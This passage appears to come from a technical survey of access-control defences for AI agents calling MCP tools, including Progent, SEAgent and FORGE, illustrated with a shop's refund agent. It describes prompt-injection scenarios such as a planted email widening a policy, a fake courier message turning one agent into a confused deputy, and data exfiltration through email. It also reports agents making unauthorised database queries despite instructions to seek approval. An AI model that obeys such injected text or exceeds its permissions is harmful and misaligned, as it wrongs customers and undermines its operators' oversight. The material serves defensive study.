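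It is also unclear how often an operator should check for changes in tools that agents aren't currently using. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions of servers in a registry for 89 days. It found that checking mainly the descriptions that had changed before would miss too many changes in the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and checking everything periodically. It did not measure how often the definitions on running servers change.

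### Code behind an unchanged definition

A hash of a tool's description doesn't detect changes to the tool's code. Koi found that the only change in version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was one added line of code, so a pinned definition would still have matched.

Updates made without malicious intent can also change what a tool call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared versions of several MCP servers by sending them identical calls. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a call change the database in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 refused the same call. Comparing tool definitions can't detect a difference like this if the definition stays the same.

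A change in a default value can also change what a prepared call does. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If the agent prepares the call under version 1.4.0 and the operator then goes back to 1.3.0 because of a fault, the call is still valid but creates a public repository. In this case the tool definitions differ, so comparing them just before the call would reveal the problem. The agent could also avoid it by stating "private" explicitly.

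When a tool runs on the operator's own machines, the operator can pin its code as well. The system in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) stores hashes of a Python tool's code and dependencies, recomputes them on every call, and stops if they differ. A similar check would have blocked a silent update to postmark-mcp 1.0.16, as would staying on version 1.0.15.

Hash and signature checks have gaps too. *MCP-38* warns that a server may load some of its code from another website while it runs. The checks also can't show that the approved code was safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that the signature on a software release covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code.

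For a remote tool, the operator doesn't have the running code, so they can't compute its hash. A version number doesn't solve this. *ProbeID* (2026) followed a set of tools for 77 days and found that seven had changed behaviour while their pinned versions stayed the same.

ProbeID instead replays recorded calls and compares the answers with the ones the tool gave when the operator admitted it. This can detect changes that no hash would show, but it isn't reliable yet. At one fixed setting, it refused only three of seven changes in the registry, and three of the four it accepted had only one recorded call to compare. A hostile server could also recognise the test calls and answer them normally, much as the Deadbugz server answered its first three calls normally. The method suits tools that read data better than tools that act, since the shop can't test create_refund every hour by refunding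 a real customer.

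## Which decisions need the arguments, the data flow or the chain of agents?

A tool list can be up to date and still lack facts that the shop's policy depends on. When the application requests the list, the refund has no amount yet, the agent hasn't read anything, and no other agent has asked it for help. A policy can test these facts only when the agent calls the tool.

### Rules about arguments

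A refund of £40 on order 1841 is right, and a refund of £4,000 on the same order is wrong. Both come from the same agent, in the same role, through the same tool, so only a rule about the arguments can separate them:

permit create_refund(order, amount) if
- role = support, and
- order = the order in the customer's ticket, and
- amount ≤ price paid − refunds already made

For order 1841, the limit is £40 − £0 = £40, so the refund of £4,000 fails. After the correct refund of £40, the limit drops to £0, so a second one fails. A flat limit of £100 would have allowed that second refund, as well as a £40 refund on somebody else's order.

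The decision point should look up the price and the earlier refunds itself. If the agent supplied them, a message that misled the agent about the amount could also mislead it about the price.

Progent, one of the systems that use a model to write an agent's rules, supports conditions like these. As Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe it, each rule allows or forbids one tool and can test its arguments with numeric comparisons, lists or text patterns. For the refund, a rule might be:

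allow create_refund when { order == 1841 and amount ≤ 40 }

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results arrive. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically when

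A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise needs approval. Suppose the first policy allows any refund on order 1841. When the agent has read the order, the model adds a limit of £40. This only removes calls, so it takes effect at once. If an email then persuades the model to add order 1842, the solver detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

However, the solver cannot check whether a narrower policy is the right one. If a false note on the order leads the model to set the limit at £90 instead of £40, the change still only removes calls, so nobody has to approve it.

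On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When they kept the first policy unchanged, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it had read any outside text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the review may not take much time.

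Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading an agent to choose one valid product over another.

### Authorising a call from its headers

A gateway can enforce a refund limit only if it can read the amount. The July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol presents the new tool-name header as a way for gateways to "route and authorize on headers directly". A refund of £40 and a refund of £4,000 both arrive with these two headers:

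Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund

The order number and the amount are in the body, so a gateway that reads only these headers has little more information when it checks the call at invocation time than it had at discovery time. Its check can still refuse calls to a tool that the agent found on an out-of-date list.

Servers can also specify arguments for clients to copy into headers. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a database tool for which the client copies the region but not the query. A gateway could use the region header to keep an agent out of one region, but the headers wouldn't show whether a query reads or deletes records.

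Model Context Protocol lets these headers carry text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not arguments of the general "number" type. A refund tool that takes the amount as 40.00 would have to take it as 4000 pence or as text for the amount to appear in a header. The server's developer also chooses which arguments to copy, so an operator can't count on the headers including the ones its policy needs.

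A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers don't match the body. Otherwise, a client could put read_order in the header and create_refund in the body. Older versions of MCP have no such rule, so a gateway that relies on arguments copied into the headers should also check the protocol version.

The specification forbids gateways and servers from treating header values as trusted input for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them. A customer number in a header doesn't prove that the caller may see that customer's data. The warning matters less for an upper limit on refunds if the server enforces the match between header and arguments, because the server will then refund the amount in the header regardless of who chose it.

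### Three permitted tools that are dangerous together

Some calls are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, reads the private data and sends it to the attacker.

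The shop's support role gives the agent all three capabilities. It can look up private data with search_customers, read untrusted text in a stranger's file with read_attachments, and write to anyone with send_email. Removing search_customers and read_attachments, which the refund task doesn't need, may not help. The task still needs send_email, and if an order includes a delivery note that the customer typed, read_order returns both private data and untrusted text.

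Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities at once. An operator can do this at discovery time by removing a tool, but in the shop's case that would mean removing one the task needs. MCP's maintainers also describe the risk as a property of the whole session, which annotations on a single tool cannot express.

*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's scheme, which labels tools red or blue. Red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue tools perform critical actions that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The agent must not mix the two. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools. The scheme is easy to apply but restrictive. If customers can write notes on their orders, read_order is red and create_refund is blue, so the shop's agent could never read an order and then refund it.

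A policy can be less strict if it tracks what the agent has read. All the tools can then stay on the list, and the gateway blocks outgoing email only after the agent has read both private data and untrusted text.

### SEAgent's labels and paths

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, is the fullest attempt to base such tracking on ABAC. It gives each tool five attributes. Three describe the operation, and the other two describe the output. The shop might label two of its tools like this, assuming that both call outside services:

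| Attribute | Possible values | read_attachments | create_refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL |
| Action | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | READ | EXECUTE |
| Sensitivity | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | HIGH | HIGH |
| Integrity of the output | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | UNFILTERED | TRUSTED |
| Privacy of the output | GENERAL, PERSONAL | PERSONAL | GENERAL |

Agents have an integrity label, and databases have labels for integrity and privacy.

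While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. If the support agent opens an attachment and then proposes a refund, the graph contains this path:

read_attachments → support agent → create_refund

Before the refund runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. In slightly simplified notation, its main rule against prompt injection is:

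Goal: deny
Path: tool A → * → tool B
Rule: A.object = EXTERNAL and A.integrity = UNFILTERED and B.action ∈ {WRITE, EXECUTE} and B.sensitivity ∈ {MODERATE, HIGH}

The goal line gives the response to a match, which could also be to allow the call or ask the user. The path line describes information that passes from one tool to another through an intermediary, here the agent. The rule line requires that tool A return unvetted content from outside and that tool B do something of at least moderate sensitivity.

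The shop's two tools match the rule, so SEAgent blocks the refund. Since the rule doesn't name specific tools, it will also cover any tool the shop adds later with the same labels. Older designs got the same advantage from an ontology.

But the rule also blocks correct refunds. If a customer attaches a photo of a broken lamp and the agent looks at it, the agent can't refund the correct £40. The shop could have SEAgent refer the refund to a person instead of blocking it, or label attachments as trusted and lose the protection.

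Another of SEAgent's rules blocks email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. If read_order is labeled as returning such data, the rule also prevents the agent from emailing the customer a confirmation. An exception for the address on the order would solve this, but the rule would then have to compare the email's recipient with that address.

SEAgent can check arguments only against text patterns. A limit of £100 would have to be a pattern such as ^([1-9]?[0-9]|100)$, and the pattern can't refer to the price of the order. Ji and colleagues mostly avoid using arguments in their rules because an attacker may have manipulated the arguments. That is a good reason not to treat an argument as evidence, but also a reason to check it. If an attacker tricks the agent into refunding £4,000, comparing the amount with the price of the order will reveal the problem.

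### When one agent asks another

Suppose the shop also has a delivery agent, which isn't allowed to use create_refund. It reads a message, supposedly from a courier, with instructions to get £90 refunded on order 1841, and passes the request to the support agent. The support agent becomes a confused deputy, because it makes the call and a policy that tests only the caller's role therefore allows the refund.

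SEAgent adds each message between agents to its graph. One rule blocks any path

agent A → * → tool B

where A is UNFILTERED and B's sensitivity is above LOW. In Ji and colleagues' example, a search agent from an outside developer asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the call. They tested this protection only with a case study because they found no large benchmark for it.

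The rule depends on whether an agent is trustworthy, not on what it is allowed to do. The shop would probably label its own delivery agent TRUSTED, so the rule wouldn't apply. The prompt injection rule might not catch the refund either. In the published matching algorithm, the wildcard * stands for exactly one participant, but two agents separate the courier's message from the refund:

courier message tool → delivery agent → support agent → create_refund

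Taken literally, the algorithm needs another rule for this longer path.

An operator could require every agent in the chain to have permission for the final call, as Agarwal and colleagues' rule does for services that run in sequence. This would stop the false courier, but it would also prevent much useful delegation, since an agent often asks another for help because it lacks a permission. For example, the delivery agent should be able to request a refund for a lost parcel. To allow this, the policy needs to check something else, such as an approval or a record that the parcel never arrived.

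### What SEAgent blocked and what it cost

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0% of the time with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues don't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent completed with SEAgent running. They measured usefulness on other benchmarks, including API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks.

They ran API-Bank in two ways. In one, they merged each conversation into a single request and left SEAgent's memory module off. In the other, they kept the conversations and turned the module on. These are the shares of tool calls and arguments that matched the reference answers:

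| Tools needed | Single request: unprotected | Single request: SEAgent | Conversation: unprotected | Conversation: SEAgent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

With single requests, SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, or 5.13% of those that needed three or more tools. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would unblock the tasks but weaken the protection, because anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles.

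Correctness fell most on conversations that need two tools, by 24 percentage points. The average across all conversations fell only from 72.97% to 68.29%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. They don't explain the drop on two-tool tasks, but the design of the memory module may be a cause.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each round of a conversation. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round could make it block an unrelated action in the next. Clearing only the graph could let an instruction from an earlier search influence the agent without a corresponding path in the graph. A language model selects which earlier messages and tool results to bring back, and SEAgent restores their links in the graph. If the model leaves out something the task needs, the agent has to work without it.

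Ji and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for these conversations. In their multi-agent tests, they measured speed and task success without labelling the tools or enforcing any rules, so the rate when agents delegate to one another is unknown.

### What the labels assume

SEAgent assumes that all tools come from a trusted development kit. This is a major limitation for MCP, where an agent may load tools from strangers' servers. SEAgent can track what tools return, but not what their descriptions say. A tool enters its graph only when an agent calls it. If a delivery-quote tool's description leads the support agent to email a stranger, and the agent never calls that tool, the graph has no path from the tool to the email.

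The labels also have to be right. Ji and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the tools, then had people correct the labels. On 80 tools, the model and the human annotators agreed closely overall, with a Cohen's κ of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For the sensitivity label, κ was only 0.77. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as LOW, while the annotators chose MODERATE because the tool could lead users to phishing sites. The sensitivity label determines whether SEAgent's main rule can apply to the tool.

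Labels stay the same while the system runs. An attachment tool is UNFILTERED even when it opens the shop's own returns form, and send_email has the same sensitivity for every recipient. Ji and colleagues defend fixed labels because they make decisions predictable and easy to audit. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) instead assigns probabilities to the initial facts and carries them through the rules, so a result can count as probably sensitive. An operator would then have to decide how much risk to accept.

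If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas ABAC policies usually deny anything they don't explicitly permit. Allowing by default keeps agents working when the policy is incomplete, but it also means that an unforeseen path or a wrong label leads to access. Incomplete service descriptions had a similar effect under older policies that listed only what they forbade. A user who answers a prompt with "Always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the broader rule.

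*AgentGuard*, from May 2026, covers more of the refund's requirements. Its policies can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the addresses a call would contact and the history of the session, so an operator could combine a refund limit with a rule about earlier attachments. But *AgentGuard* reports no evaluation, so there are no figures for blocked attacks or false alarms. It also leaves protection for groups of agents to future work.

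### Following dependencies through any number of steps

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that handles longer chains by recording which earlier events may have influenced each action. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the system, then called PCAS, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The latest version of the FORGE paper gives separate results for each test.

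FORGE's policies use Datalog, a language for database queries. In simplified form, its rule against the three-capability combination is:

deny(action) if external_send(action) and tainted(action) and has_secret(action)

tainted(event) if untrusted_input(event)

tainted(event) if depends_on(event, earlier) and tainted(earlier)

The last line refers to itself, so the taint passes through any number of agents and tools. Similar rules spread the "has_secret" label. In the shop, the courier's message would taint the delivery agent's request, then the support agent's reply, then the refund. A rule that denied tainted refunds would block this one however long the chain was.

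FORGE can't observe which words influenced a model, so it treats each new message as depending on everything in the model's context. Once the support agent has read an attachment, everything it does with that attachment in context counts as tainted. FORGE may therefore block actions that the attachment didn't influence. Its guarantee also requires that every relevant action pass through its monitor and that the recorded facts be accurate. A program that opens its own network connection could bypass the monitor.

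FORGE can also require an approval before a delegated call. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a group of agents that assess drug side effects. An agent had to register its use of a US government drug database and act for a user with the right role. Each approval covered only one session, and a blocked agent could request approval and try again. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, although their instructions told them to get approval. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. The test shows that FORGE can enforce an approval procedure, but it doesn't show that the approver would turn down a bad request.

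The test closest to the shop's situation used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's written policies into Datalog and ran three models with and without enforcement. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns the reason, so the agent can try to correct itself.

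Someone still has to write these policies carefully. A language model can translate written rules into Datalog, but it may omit a condition or add one, and FORGE would then enforce the incorrect policy.

Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo to compare policies on arguments and data flow with a filter on the tool list. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and in all four of these conditions the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

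| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the tools for each request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow labels | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules about each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy forbids consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and more than half of the agent's ordinary tasks fail as a result. SEAgent uses different labels, but its main rule is similar, so its 0% attack rate on AgentDojo may also have come with many failed tasks.

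The policy in the last row instead checks whether the user asked for the action and whether the action's target comes from an acceptable source, so it can permit a correct refund even after the agent has opened an attachment. Agents completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under this policy as under the information-flow policy, with almost the same protection.

Filtering the tool list disrupted the agent's work less than either FORGE policy, but it let through more than three times as many attacks as the rules about actions and arguments. This is because the filter doesn't control how the agent uses the remaining tools.
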